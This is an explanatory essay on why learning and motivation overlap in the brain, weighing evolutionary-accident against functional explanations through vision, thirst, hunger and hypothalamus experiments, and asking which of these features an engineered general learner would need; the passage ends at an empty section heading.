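# Why learning and motivation are intertwined in the brain, and whether an engineered general learner needs the same

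## The two-part model of the brain and the question of what can be left out

An animal's brain learns about the world and also drives the animal to seek food, water, warmth and mates. The circuits for learning and motivation overlap, and the overlap extends to the gut, the hormones and most of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Researchers disagree about why. Evolution modifies what already exists, so the overlap may be a leftover with no present use. Or it may serve a function that any system with needs and a capacity to learn would require. An engineer building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, could omit any part of the overlap that is a leftover but would have to reproduce the function of any part that is necessary.

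Vision offers a small, well-studied version of the disagreement. Mammals process what they see twice, in the visual cortex at the back of the head and in the superior colliculus, a small structure in the roof of the midbrain. *Seeing without a Scene* (Rafal, 2024) describes the midbrain route, which picks out conspicuous targets in all vertebrates. Two writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this doubling.

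### Two visual systems

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, sees the brain's paired visual and auditory systems as a sign of clumsy design. Linden (2008), in *Brain Evolution and Human Cognition*, starts from an experiment that Larry Weiskrantz ran at Oxford in 1975. Weiskrantz's patients had damage to the visual cortex and reported seeing nothing. He handed them a letter and asked them to post it through a slot that was either horizontal or vertical. They protested that they would only be guessing, yet a large share of them turned the letter the right way far more often than chance would predict. Linden's explanation is that the midbrain visual system had survived the injury and guided the hand without conscious sight. He thinks mammals have both the midbrain and cortical systems because evolution builds on old structures without removing them, like someone making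 a racing car out of a Model T Ford under rules that allow adding parts but never removing them. In the video *The Brain is a 'Freaking Mess'*, Linden said of the paired systems, "No engineer ever would have designed it like this," though he granted that the result works pretty well.

Steven Byrnes (revised 2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, replies that he would put both systems into an AGI on purpose. Byrnes is a physicist who turned to AI safety, and his argument is about what a genome can and cannot specify.

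1. Some reactions have to work before the animal has had a chance to learn them. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird coming down, and a mouse that had to find this out by trial and error would not get many trials.
2. The genome therefore has to supply a detector for the shape and a connection from that detector to the circuit that makes the mouse run.
3. The visual cortex begins life without useful content and picks up patterns from whatever the animal happens to see. Some group of cortical neurons may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, or none may.
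4. Even where such a group forms, its membership depends on the history of that one mouse, and the genome was complete before the history began.
5. A connection laid down in advance thus has no known place in the cortex to start from. It has to start from a detector whose meaning does not depend on learning, and the superior colliculus contains one.

The cortex is still necessary because many useful patterns are too specific for any innate detector, and only a learning system can pick them up. Byrnes's example is the smell of one particular tree.

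The 2022 essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* extends the point from shapes to ideas. It compares the genome to an engineer scanning a trained neural network to find where it stores "tree". The essay argues that the idea of death does not form at a predictable location in the brain, so the genome cannot attach fear to it directly.

Linden's own lecture supplies the premise that Byrnes needs. Linden estimates that the human brain has roughly 500 trillion connections and the human genome about 23,000 genes, and he concludes that DNA can give only a rough map, with experience determining the fine wiring. If that is right, the genome cannot identify in advance which cortical neurons will respond to hawks. Linden and Byrnes agree about this constraint but disagree about whether a second visual system is a sensible response to it.

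The case for an innate detector holds even if the genome doesn't specify where in the cortex a learned concept will be. The genome could instead encode a few crude templates of a bird's outline, plus a rule that strengthens connections from whichever cortical neurons are most active when a template matches. An innate reaction would then become linked to a learned concept. This seems workable, and Byrnes's own model includes something close to it. But some circuit has to register the match before the cortex has learned anything, and that circuit is a second visual processor, which here also helps link the reaction to the concept.

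Byrnes's argument establishes a need for some detectors with fixed meanings outside the learning system, but not for everything the colliculus does. It also fits some senses better than others. Byrnes holds that taste and smell have their own innate processors, but the innate route for smell is obscure enough that he wrote a separate post titled *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*. Fruit flies support his argument better. Their odour signals go both to the mushroom body, a learning centre, and to a separate region called the lateral horn. The ancestors of flies and mammals diverged some 700 million years ago, so a similar pair of pathways in both counts against explaining the mammalian pair as the result of a late addition to an older system.

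### Learning and steering

The dispute about vision reflects Byrnes's division of the whole brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus (which stores memories of events), the striatum (a deep region involved in choosing actions), the amygdala and the cerebellum. In his account, these parts start out without useful content and learn within a lifetime. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which is mostly innate and produces reflexes, drives and reward signals.

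Byrnes likens the rules in the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, such as the part of a tax program that lists which form goes with which state. The rules are specific and somewhat arbitrary, and nobody could derive them from general principles. For example, when an animal is undernourished, the Steering Subsystem makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain.

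"Reward" is used here as in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives a number scoring how well it did. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into that number. The same learning algorithm can become strong at chess or at Go, depending on the rewards and boards it is given. Byrnes thinks something similar explains why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, though squirrel and human cortex run broadly similar algorithms. Drives, such as hunger, are the innate causes of finding some outcomes rewarding or aversive. Together with a great deal of learned content, they lead a person to goals, such as wanting to get out of debt.

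The Steering Subsystem contains no learned concepts, which raises the question of how learned content could ever set off an innate reaction. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, even though nothing in the hypothalamus represents "scientist" or "admiration". Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors of innate reactions, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each predictor takes input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and forecasts one thing that the Steering Subsystem is about to do, such as raise goosebumps or make the animal cry. It then learns from whether the reaction occurs, reducing the influence of inputs that made the forecast wrong and keeping that of inputs that helped. After enough corrections, a purely learned thought can trigger the forecast,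 which goes back to the Steering Subsystem and can be acted on there. Marblestone suggests that there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. He also says that the theory is far from validated in its details, and that testing it would probably take several years and very large brain-mapping projects.

So even in a two-part model of the brain, a lot passes between the parts. By comparison, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's reward rule checks for checkmate and gives the winner plus one and the loser minus one. The rule needs no forecast from the learner and doesn't have to account for hunger. This is a very pure case of a separated design, meaning an engineered agent whose reward function is a distinct component, joined to the learner by a few specified signals.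 The brain's two parts exchange much more, and the practical question is how much of that exchange a separated design could omit and still produce an agent that learns generally and has drives.

The weakest point of the model is probably its premise that the cortex starts without useful content. Byrnes defends it in an earlier instalment of the same series, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. "Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). The premise allows for innate learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates. A network with random starting weights has those too, and its first outputs are still useless. He cites studies of newborns, including a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph claim that the cortex has no control over the movements of eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Byrnes acknowledges that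 evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would reject the premise, and he is unsure how many neuroscientists would accept it.

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids have stayed shut since birth. Edges have been around for as long as eyes have, so the commenter argued that evolution should have given the cortex a head start on them. Byrnes allows that learning can begin before birth, perhaps from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina, which would explain some of this. If the head start is innate, the genome would have a few reliable locations in the cortex to connect to, and perhaps others that it could infer from those. But an edge at a certain angle is much simpler than a diving hawk, let alone an admired colleague. The argument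 about vision is therefore somewhat weaker for simple features, but it mostly holds for anything an animal has to learn from experience.

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part learns its content, and he holds that both subsystems are ancient. He concedes that his model resembles the triune brain, the "lizard brain" model that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In that model, a reptilian core evolved first, then an emotional "limbic system", and last the rational neocortex. That history is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three. Chen and Macosko add that the division does not separate base urges from higher feelings, since they place compassion and curiosity among the innate drives. Linden's lecture, with its lizard brain under a mouse brain under a human one, is much closer to the triune model.

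### Three views of the overlap

Learning and motivation can be *entangled* in two senses. Separate parts of the brain may handle them and exchange many signals, or the same cells, regions or chemicals may carry both. An engineer can replace one of two separate parts if the replacement sends and receives the right signals, but when a single cell does both jobs, there is no separate part to replace. Much of the disagreement is about how often each arrangement occurs in the brain.

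Linden holds that the entanglement is real and largely accidental. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar case about the human mind in his 2008 book *Kluge*, named after an engineer's word for something that works but that a designer starting over would not choose. Linden argues that evolution solves immediate problems with existing parts, and side effects accumulate. In his example, a pleasure circuit that evolved for food, water and sex later became connected to circuits for social judgement, so praise feels good. This connection may have helped groups of hunter-gatherers stay together, but it also left people open to all sorts of cultural influences. Linden warns against assuming that each of these influences is useful because the machinery evolved.

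The warning is sound, and it also applies to claims that a design is clumsy. Showing that a design is clumsy requires describing a better one that does the same job, and Linden's remark about engineers does not describe one. *Brain Evolution*, a review of his book *The Accidental Mind*, finds his claim that the brain's design is flawed unconvincing and criticizes him for citing little recent research to support it. The reviewer also asks why anyone would build robots that imitate a badly designed brain. That objection is weaker, because people copy things that work whether or not they are elegant.

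In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa says he thinks that the entanglement is real and is how the brain works. De Brigard (2024), in *Luiz Pessoa's The Entangled Brain*, summarises the book as saying that perception, emotion, motivation and thought arise from large, overlapping networks that regroup with the task, rather than from regions with one function each. Pessoa's opening example is the superior colliculus, which in mammals responds to the state of the body as well as to light, so the same sight can prompt approach or retreat. In a passage quoted in Downes's *Entangled Brains*, Pessoa describes parts of the brain forming coalitions that "jointly do their job", with no master controller.

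Pessoa's subject is how existing brains work, and a description of how a brain achieves something does not rule out other ways of achieving it. His account could be read as suggesting that an engineer who puts motivation in a separate module will lose whatever the coalitions were doing, but it does not establish this. De Brigard notes that structures with dense connections in both directions may still be analyzable into parts with separate functions. Difficulty in predicting a system is also weak evidence that it lacks parts. Engineers design cars as assemblies of distinct components, yet a mechanic may need an afternoon of tests to find out which component is making a noise.

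Byrnes, Chen and Macosko argue that people overstate the entanglement. Chen and Macosko call the subsystems "tightly coupled" and describe influence in both directions, but all three deny that this coupling makes the subsystems a single system. They point out that the hypothalamus and brainstem have far more varied cell types than the cortex, which they take as a sign that the two parts grew by different rules. Chen and Macosko's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It credits Byrnes with inspiring the concept, so it should not count as a second team reaching the same idea independently. The cell counts come from brain atlases that other groups helped produce, and they would stand even if the theory failed.

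These views conflict less than they first appear to, because different parts of the brain may be organized differently. Byrnes could be right that hunger and learning occupy separate circuits, Pessoa that some chemical signal serves both, and Linden that a particular nerve takes an odd route.

### Four verdicts

For an engineer, then, "accidental or functional?" is too coarse a question, and four answers are more useful than two.

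| Verdict | What it means | Everyday example | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The feature does nothing that a learner needs | A light switch sits behind the door because someone once rehung the door | Leave it out |
| Answer to a limit machines do not share | The feature solves a problem that living tissue has and a machine lacks | A long-distance lorry has a bunk because drivers sleep; a driverless lorry needs none | Leave it out, after checking that the limit really is absent |
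| Necessary job done in an optional way | Any general learner with drives must get the job done, but several arrangements would do it | A clock needs something that repeats at a steady rate, and a pendulum or a quartz crystal will serve | Keep the job and choose the means |
| Necessary arrangement | Nothing without this arrangement can do the job | A lock must hold some record of the key it accepts, whether the key is brass or an electronic card | Build it in |

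The last two rows are both cases of functional necessity and are often confused, but the doubling of vision shows that they differ. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to find approaching vehicles aversive from its first day. She could connect the camera to a hand-written rule or to a ready-made classifier trained elsewhere. She could also let the robot's own visual network learn for a while, test it with labelled pictures, find the units that respond to vehicles and attach the aversive signal there, which no genome can do. Even this may not escape Byrnes's argument, because the network goes on learning and the units may come to respond to something else. She can prevent that by freezing a copy of the network and taking the signal from the copy, but the robot then has two visual systems.

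In each version, something recognises vehicles by a standard that the robot's later learning does not change. Any learner whose drives concern things it has to recognise seems to need such a standard. A chess program does not, because the rules define checkmate exactly and the software can read the position directly. A midbrain structure with its own nerve from the eye is only one way to meet the need. The doubling therefore belongs in the third row of the table. Byrnes has the stronger argument about engineering, but Linden could still be right about how mammals acquired this particular version.

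How a feature arose and whether a learner needs it are separate questions, and the best example is in Linden's own lecture. He argues that memory came out of a workaround. In his account, neurons are poor processors, so a clever brain needs an enormous number of them. The genome cannot specify that much wiring, so experience has to complete it, and wiring that experience can alter is the basis of memory. Even if he is right about every step, and memory is a by-product of slow, leaky cells, no one could build a general learner without it.

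An engineer also has to judge each feature separately, because one circuit can contain several that deserve different verdicts. The rule for an undernourished animal, for example, reduces fertility and growth, dulls pain, and makes food more rewarding. Reducing fertility and growth saves energy in a body that breeds and grows, and most machines have no such body. Dulling pain makes a starving animal willing to take risks for food, and this might or might not have a counterpart in a robot with sensors that report damage. Making food more rewarding when the body is short of it looks much harder to give up, because an agent that has to keep itself supplied with energy needs some way for its current needs to alter what it pursues. Animals do this with hormones and specialised neurons, but in a robot a battery gauge feeding into the reward function might be enough. A robot's lack of a stomach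 is therefore a reason to leave out the hormones, but not the link between energy and reward.

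## Describing exactly what is entangled with what

Learning and motivation are probably connected throughout the brain, but that claim is too vague to test. A testable version would specify a place, the two functions involved and how they are connected there. Sharing a region is different from sharing cells, so the two senses of entanglement become three possibilities.

1. Distinct parts exchange many signals. For example, one group of cells tracks the body's need for water, another has learned which smell comes before water, and the thirst cells send messages to the smell cells.
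2. One region holds both functions in different cells, as a dentist and an accountant might rent rooms on the same floor.
3. The same cells carry both functions.

Silencing experiments can help tell these cases apart. If distinct parts exchange signals, each part should still work when an experimenter cuts the link and supplies a substitute signal. If a region holds two sets of cells, silencing the whole region should abolish both functions, but silencing one set should abolish only one. If the same cells do both jobs, no choice of cells to silence will separate the functions. This last case is hard to establish because someone may later find a finer way to sort the cells.

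Recordings alone are much less informative. A robot's battery gauge, for example, might send its reading to every unit of the network that chooses actions. A researcher could then work out the battery level by recording from almost any of those units. Many units would also respond more strongly to the sight of the charging dock when the battery was low, so need and learned knowledge would appear to share units. Yet the gauge is a separate part, and an engineer could replace it with a dial and turn the dial to make the robot seek the dock.

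### Thirst across the mouse brain

*Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (Allen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 thirsty mice. Each mouse had learned that licking a spout produced water after one odour and nothing after another. The mice licked after the water odour nearly every time, over an average of 226 trials, until they had drunk enough and stopped. The experimenters then presented the odours several dozen more times while the mice ignored them.

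In a thirsty mouse, the water odour set off activity in the smell regions within about 150 milliseconds and in every recorded region within about 300. In a sated mouse, the same odour produced only a brief response. Thirst also changed brain activity before any odour arrived. The resting firing rate of about 35 per cent of the neurons shifted as the mouse became sated.

Most neurons in most regions tracked only one thing: the mouse's state, the odour or the licking. Nearly every region contained some neurons of each type, so the signals overlap much more within regions than within single cells. Thirst did, however, alter the responses of some of the odour neurons.

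The researchers then used light to turn on the thirst signal in seven mice by activating certain neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure that senses the concentration of the blood. When the light came on, mice that had just drunk their fill began licking again. They responded to 94 per cent of the water odours, compared with 97 per cent when naturally thirsty. Across the brain, 67 per cent of the neurons whose firing had slowed as the mice became sated sped up again, and 71 per cent of those whose firing had sped up slowed down. When the light went off, the mice's behaviour and brain activity returned to the sated state.

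This is close to turning the robot's dial. A small group of cells can set the state of much of the brain, as one would expect if a distinct part were broadcasting to the rest. The result removes the main reason to think that widespread thirst activity requires a widespread thirst mechanism, though it doesn't prove that every receiving region is separable from the thirst circuit.

The mice already knew what the odours meant, so the experiment shows that thirst changes how they use learned knowledge, but it does not test whether thirst changes how they acquire it.

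### Hunger neurons and the sight of food

Signals also travel in the other direction, from perception to the circuits for drives. The best-known example concerns AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. Activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. Destroying them makes an adult mouse stop eating, though newborn mice tolerate the loss.

When a hungry mouse is given food, these neurons become less active, mostly before it starts eating. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, placed an optical fibre above the neurons to measure light from a protein that glows more brightly as they fire. They kept mice without food overnight and then dropped a pellet of chow into the cage. The signal fell by 37 per cent within five minutes, and on average 96 per cent of the fall was complete before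 the first bite. Researchers had mostly thought these neurons tracked hormones and nutrients in the blood, including ghrelin, a hunger hormone from the gut, in which case their activity should have fallen gradually during the meal.

Several variations helped to show what the neurons were responding to.

| What the mouse encountered | Change in AgRP signal |
|---|---|
| Chow, after a night without food | Down 37% at five minutes |
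| Peanut butter, after a night without food | Down 54% at five minutes |
| A rubber stopper the size of a pellet, after a night without food | Little change |
| Chow, when already well fed | Little change |
| Peanut butter, when already well fed | Down 24% at five minutes |
| Peanut butter in a container it could not open, after a night without food | Down 39% at two minutes |
| The smell of hidden peanut butter, after a night without food | Down 12% at one minute, back to normal within eight |

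If the experimenters took the chow away after two minutes, the signal rose again, about ten times more slowly than it had fallen. Chen and colleagues concluded that the neurons adjust to a meal before the animal eats it. They suggest that this stops the animal from searching once it has found food.

It is less clear how much of this forecast the mice had learned. The signal fell the first time a mouse ever encountered chocolate, so the response does not need training with that food. But by the fourth encounter the response was more than twice as fast, which suggests that learning contributes. The speed of the drop also suggests that the information arrives along nerves rather than through the blood. Byrnes's learned predictors of innate reactions could supply such a forecast, but the experiment did not identify which cells send the signal.

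The fibre collects light from many neurons at once, so the method also can't detect a minority that became more active. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the total signal fell too far for any such minority to be large.

The hunger signal combines what the body lacks with what the animal expects to get, so it is more complicated than the battery gauge an engineer might build. The two could still be separate inputs to a simple sum, and the experiment's results don't depend on the hunger neurons themselves doing the learning.

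### Learning inside the hypothalamus

The lateral hypothalamus, the outer part of the hypothalamus, is harder to fit into the two-part model. Stimulating it makes animals eat, and Byrnes counts the hypothalamus as a core part of the Steering Subsystem, which he says contains no learned concepts. Researchers usually thought that this region supplies the basic motivation to feed and that the forebrain learns when to trigger it. Sharpe and colleagues propose instead that the lateral hypothalamus itself stores what the animal has learned about cues that lead to food.

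In *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode Reward Predictions* (2017), Sharpe, Marchant and colleagues used light to silence neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons. Rats failed to learn that a cue predicted a reward if the neurons were silenced during learning. If the neurons were silenced after the rats had learned, the cue no longer set off reward-seeking behaviour. They also found that the neurons send a signal about expected reward to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons, where it affects later learning.

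These results show that the neurons matter for learning, but they don't quite show that the neurons store anything. If someone cuts the line during a language lesson by telephone, the pupil stops learning, although the line stores no vocabulary. The GABA neurons might likewise carry a signal that another region needs to learn, and that the animal needs again when it acts on the cue.

A later experiment casts doubt on the simple picture of a fixed relay. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2021), in *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, silenced the same class of neurons while rats learned to fear a tone that came before a shock. The neurons played no part in rats that had never learned about rewards, but they were important for learning the fear in rats that had. So a rat's history changes which kinds of learning this part of the hypothalamus contributes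 to. Silencing the neurons while rats learned how neutral cues went together improved the learning, whatever the rats' history. The neurons seem to bias learning towards events that matter to the animal and away from those that don't.

Chen and Macosko allow for some change in the Steering Subsystem. They point out that puberty, body fat and social rank can alter the strength of innate drives, and compare this to updating a variable in a program. But strengthening a drive differs from storing a record that a particular tone comes before food. If the lateral hypothalamus does store such records, then the boundary between learning and steering runs through the hypothalamus rather than around it. That would matter for Byrnes's map of the brain, but less for an engineer, provided that different cells do the learning and the steering.

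Some evidence suggests that seeking food and eating it depend on partly separate wiring within the lateral hypothalamus. Nieh, Matthews and colleagues studied the loop between this region and the ventral tegmental area in mice. Hypothalamic neurons that send signals to the ventral tegmental area tracked the learned action of seeking a reward, whether or not a reward was available. Other hypothalamic neurons, which receive signals from that area, tracked both the cues that predict a reward and the unexpected absence of one. Inhibiting the pathway from the hypothalamus to the ventral tegmental area reduced compulsive sugar-seeking, but hungry mice still ate normally.

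Siemian and colleagues found a further division among the GABA neurons by comparing the whole class with a subgroup that responds to leptin, a hormone from body fat. Manipulating the whole class changed how much mice ate, but manipulating the leptin subgroup did not. However, only the leptin subgroup's activity distinguished between cues the mice had learned. The separation is incomplete, because activating or inhibiting either population disrupted the mice's ability to respond differently to the cues.

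The lateral hypothalamus is therefore a clear case of one region serving two functions, but it is still unknown whether any single cell there serves both. "GABA neurons" is a very broad label, and silencing the whole class cannot show that each neuron does everything the class does.

### The amygdala's connections

*A Network Model of the Emotional Brain* (Pessoa, 2017) gives evidence for entanglement on a larger scale. It describes a core of 17 regions in the macaque cortex in which 92 per cent of all possible connections exist. It also points out that nearly the entire cortex sends fibres to the striatum, and that signals return from there to the cortex through a chain of deeper structures.

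Pessoa's main example is the amygdala, which helps an animal respond to things that matter to it. In the essay *Emotion beyond brain regions*, he notes that the primate amygdala sends fibres to nearly every stage of the visual cortex. The importance of a sight can therefore affect how the brain processes it, as well as how the animal responds. Amygdala signals can also reach nearly all of the prefrontal cortex through at most one further connection. Pessoa concludes that the mind and brain do not divide into "emotion" and "cognition".

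Dense wiring is good evidence that parts exchange many signals, but De Brigard noted that densely connected parts may still have separate functions. Pessoa also uses brain imaging to show that many regions belong to several networks at once. But each point in a brain scan averages over many cells, so neighbouring cells with different functions would look the same as cells that each have two functions.

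Pessoa has a stronger argument from an experiment in which researchers chemically inactivated the amygdala in macaques. Activity in several other regions, including the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, became less coordinated, which shows that the amygdala affects that coordination. But the regions could have been coordinated only because they shared an input from the amygdala, without any of them performing part of another's function.

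Pessoa's categories don't match Byrnes's, which also limits what this evidence can settle. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem along with the cortex, so many of the connections Pessoa describes run between two learning areas. The connections most relevant to drives link the amygdala to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Pessoa documents many of those too, and they carry signals both ways.

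### Evidence that the functions can come apart

In a much older experiment, *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren (1978) studied rats whose brainstem had been surgically disconnected from the forebrain. These rats still showed satiation, accepting food in the mouth when they needed it and rejecting it when they had had enough. However, they failed to learn to avoid a taste that had come before an illness, which normal rats learn readily.

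The result supports the idea that a basic form of need-sensitive behaviour can occur without the forebrain's learning. The cut removes the influence of the hypothalamus, which belongs to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, and spares the cerebellum, which belongs to his Learning Subsystem, so it doesn't separate the two subsystems. The experiment shows that motivation can partly work without one kind of learning, but not that the forebrain could go on learning normally without any signals from the brain regions below it.

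The newest evidence that the two parts are separable comes from how they are built. In 2023, several teams published atlases that sorted the cells of the whole mouse brain by their active genes. The atlases showed that cell types vary most in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and hippocampus mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations. This surprised neuroscientists, who had expected the cortex to be especially varied, with one 2004 estimate putting it at perhaps 1,000 cell types.

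In their unreviewed preprint, written with help from Byrnes, Chen and Macosko express the contrast as two scaling laws. If a region has *N* neurons and *T* types of neuron, they propose that roughly

*T = c × N^b*

where *c* is a constant and the exponent *b* differs between the subsystems. When *b* is below 1, as they propose for the Learning Subsystem, a region with ten times as many neurons has fewer than ten times as many types. When *b* is above 1, as they propose for the Steering Subsystem, it has more than ten times as many. They think learning regions grow by copying a general-purpose unit, in the way that engineers enlarge an artificial neural network by adding more of the same. Steering regions grow by adding new specialised circuits, such as the one that coordinates swallowing with breathing so that food does not enter the airway.

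This pattern fits a division between learning and steering, but the inference needs care. The comparison is across regions of the mouse brain, and the counts depend on where the atlas makers drew the boundaries between regions and between types. More importantly, systems that are built differently can still depend on each other to work, as a car's engine and gearbox do.

Chen and Macosko point to more direct evidence from rodent experiments, in which stimulating different groups of steering cells can drive thirst, itch, nausea or a craving for air. An experimenter can therefore switch on one drive fairly selectively. But the cell atlases that separate these parts also show a lot of chemical signalling between them. They reveal dozens of signalling systems that use neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers. Many of these systems begin in steering cells and act on receptors throughout the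 brain.

### How recordings can mislead

Much of the evidence for brain-wide overlap relies on decoding, in which researchers train a program to tell from recorded neural activity alone whether, for example, a mouse is thirsty. Successful decoding shows that a region contains the information, but not that any other part of the brain uses it, just as a visitor could tell the time from the shadows in an office where everyone relies on a clock.

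In the thirst experiment, the mice licked for water during stimulation, and the decoder read activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and some other regions as thirsty. It still read activity in the medial prefrontal cortex as sated, so the mice evidently did not need a thirsty pattern there to perform the task. Allen and colleagues suggest that this region may have tracked how much the animals had recently drunk. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on one to three recordings for each of these cortical regions. They also say that the function of the brain-wide patterns is still unknown, and that probably only some regions are necessary for such a simple task.

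A failure to decode can also mislead. The researchers trained the program only on trials with thirsty mice, and when the mice were sated, it lost most of its ability to tell the two odours apart in many regions. The odour information may have disappeared from those regions, or it may have taken a form the program wasn't trained to read. Smell regions still distinguished the odours well, so at least the first stages of processing remained intact.

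Movement causes a further problem. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, showed that the spontaneous behavior of mice changes activity across the brain. Musall and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, found that fidgets with no role in the task explained much of the trial-to-trial variation in cortical activity. The International Brain Laboratory's 2025 map of the mouse brain shows activity related to movement almost everywhere.

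Some of what looks like a thirst signal could be a movement signal, because a thirsty mouse may sniff more, hold itself differently or twitch its whiskers. Licking cannot explain the spread of the odour response in the thirst experiment, because the first lick came about 860 milliseconds after the odour, long after activity had reached every recorded region. But smaller movements could have started sooner. The stimulation doesn't fully rule out movement as an explanation either, since it might restore restlessness along with thirst. A stricter test would compare thirsty and sated moments in which the mouse was moving in the same way.

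Human studies have the same weakness. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* (Armstrong and Kavouras, 2019) reviewed ten brain-imaging studies of thirst and found that none reported controlling for swallowing or tongue movements. Five of the areas that were often active during thirst also became active when people swallowed, moved their tongues or felt something touch their tongues.

Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks*, avoided some of this by scanning 20 volunteers at rest, before and after 12 hours without anything containing water, and again after they drank a litre of water. Coordination between a thirst centre in the hypothalamus and three large cortical networks weakened during dehydration and recovered afterwards. But the volunteers had also gone without nearly all food, and the study measured correlations,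 so it cannot show that thirst signals caused the changes or that the networks are necessary for drinking.

### The overlaps that need explaining

Five overlaps survive these doubts well enough to need an explanation.

1. Thirst changes how the brain responds to learned cues, and the effect reaches far beyond the cells that sense the body's need. A small group of cells can produce it, so the puzzle is why the signal goes to so many places.
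2. Hunger neurons respond to food that the animal expects to eat. The forecast could have acted on some later stage and left the hunger signal alone, yet it changes the hunger signal itself.
3. The lateral hypothalamus takes part in learning about cues as well as in feeding. Separate cells account for some of this, and perhaps for all of it.
4. Signals about what matters to an animal reach the regions that perceive and plan, including nearly every stage of a primate's visual cortex.
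5. Dopamine has a part in both learning and motivation, which makes it the strongest candidate for a single chemical that carries both.

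## Testing whether history, development or cost explains the overlap

Biologists have several explanations for untidy anatomy: evolution can only alter what is already there, a genome is too small to list every connection in a brain, and nerve cells use a lot of energy. At least one of these constraints will seem to fit almost any overlap between learning and motivation, so such explanations deserve suspicion. A constraint explains an overlap only if it predicts that particular overlap and the overlap shrinks or disappears where the constraint is lifted.

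Suppose two flatmates share a car and say they cannot afford a second one. If one of them inherits a fortune and they still share, money was not the whole explanation. Limited parking might be another reason.

If testing suggests that a constraint doesn't explain the overlap, the overlap is more likely to do something useful, and an engineer should be more hesitant to leave it out. Researchers can't rerun evolution with nerve fibres that need fewer resources, but they have evolved circuits on chips and in simulations, removed brain cells at different ages, and compared animals whose ancestors diverged long ago.

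### Tinkering and its critics

The best-known statement of the case from history is François Jacob's lecture *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). Jacob thinks natural selection works more like a tinkerer than an engineer. An engineer has a plan, orders materials that suit it, and gets close to the best result that current technology allows, whereas a tinkerer has no particular project and makes something workable from whatever is lying around. His example is the lung, which began in fish that lived in stagnant pools and swallowed air. They absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet, so a larger gullet surface helped them survive, and pouches in that surface gradually became lungs.

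Jacob's image combines two claims, that evolution reuses old parts and that the results are imperfect. *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, a history of the metaphor, credits Jacob with linking it to imperfection, whereas Darwin had used it to describe how evolution proceeds. The first claim can be true without the second, since a lung made from a piece of gullet may still be a very good lung. Only the claim about imperfection gives an engineer a reason to leave something out.

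Jacob's last example is the human brain. He describes a new cortex that took over intellectual work while an older structure kept controlling the emotions, with poor coordination between the two, and he compares the result to a horse cart fitted with a jet engine. This example relies on MacLean's mistaken history of the brain. The cortex was never a late addition to a finished emotional brain, so a hasty addition can't explain the overlap between them.

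Another of Jacob's examples points the other way. In many birds, seeing a mate in the right season triggers courtship, mating and care of the young almost automatically. Jacob argues that as behaviour evolved to be less rigid, the old signals no longer guaranteed mating, so something else had to motivate animals to mate, and pleasure was part of what did. He presents this as tinkering, but any flexible agent would have a similar need, because without fixed routines it needs something to make some outcomes worth pursuing.

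Two years later, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the opposite habit of assuming that every trait exists because it is useful. *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) is named after the tapering spaces between the arches under the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on arches creates these spaces anyway, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect put them there to hold mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complain that biologists divide an animal into separate traits, make up a use for each one, and accept the story because it sounds plausible. They also object to confusing a trait's present use with its origin. They write that a male tyrannosaur may have used its tiny front legs to stroke its mate, but that this would not explain why the legs became tiny.

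One alternative they list is a structure that has no use of its own and appears because it develops together with something useful. The learning role of the lateral hypothalamus could be an example. Perhaps the same genes build its feeding cells and the cells of some learning region, and the feeding cells gained the ability to change with experience as a by-product. But this explanation is only plausible, and it needs evidence as much as one based on usefulness does.

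### An evolved circuit with no tidy parts

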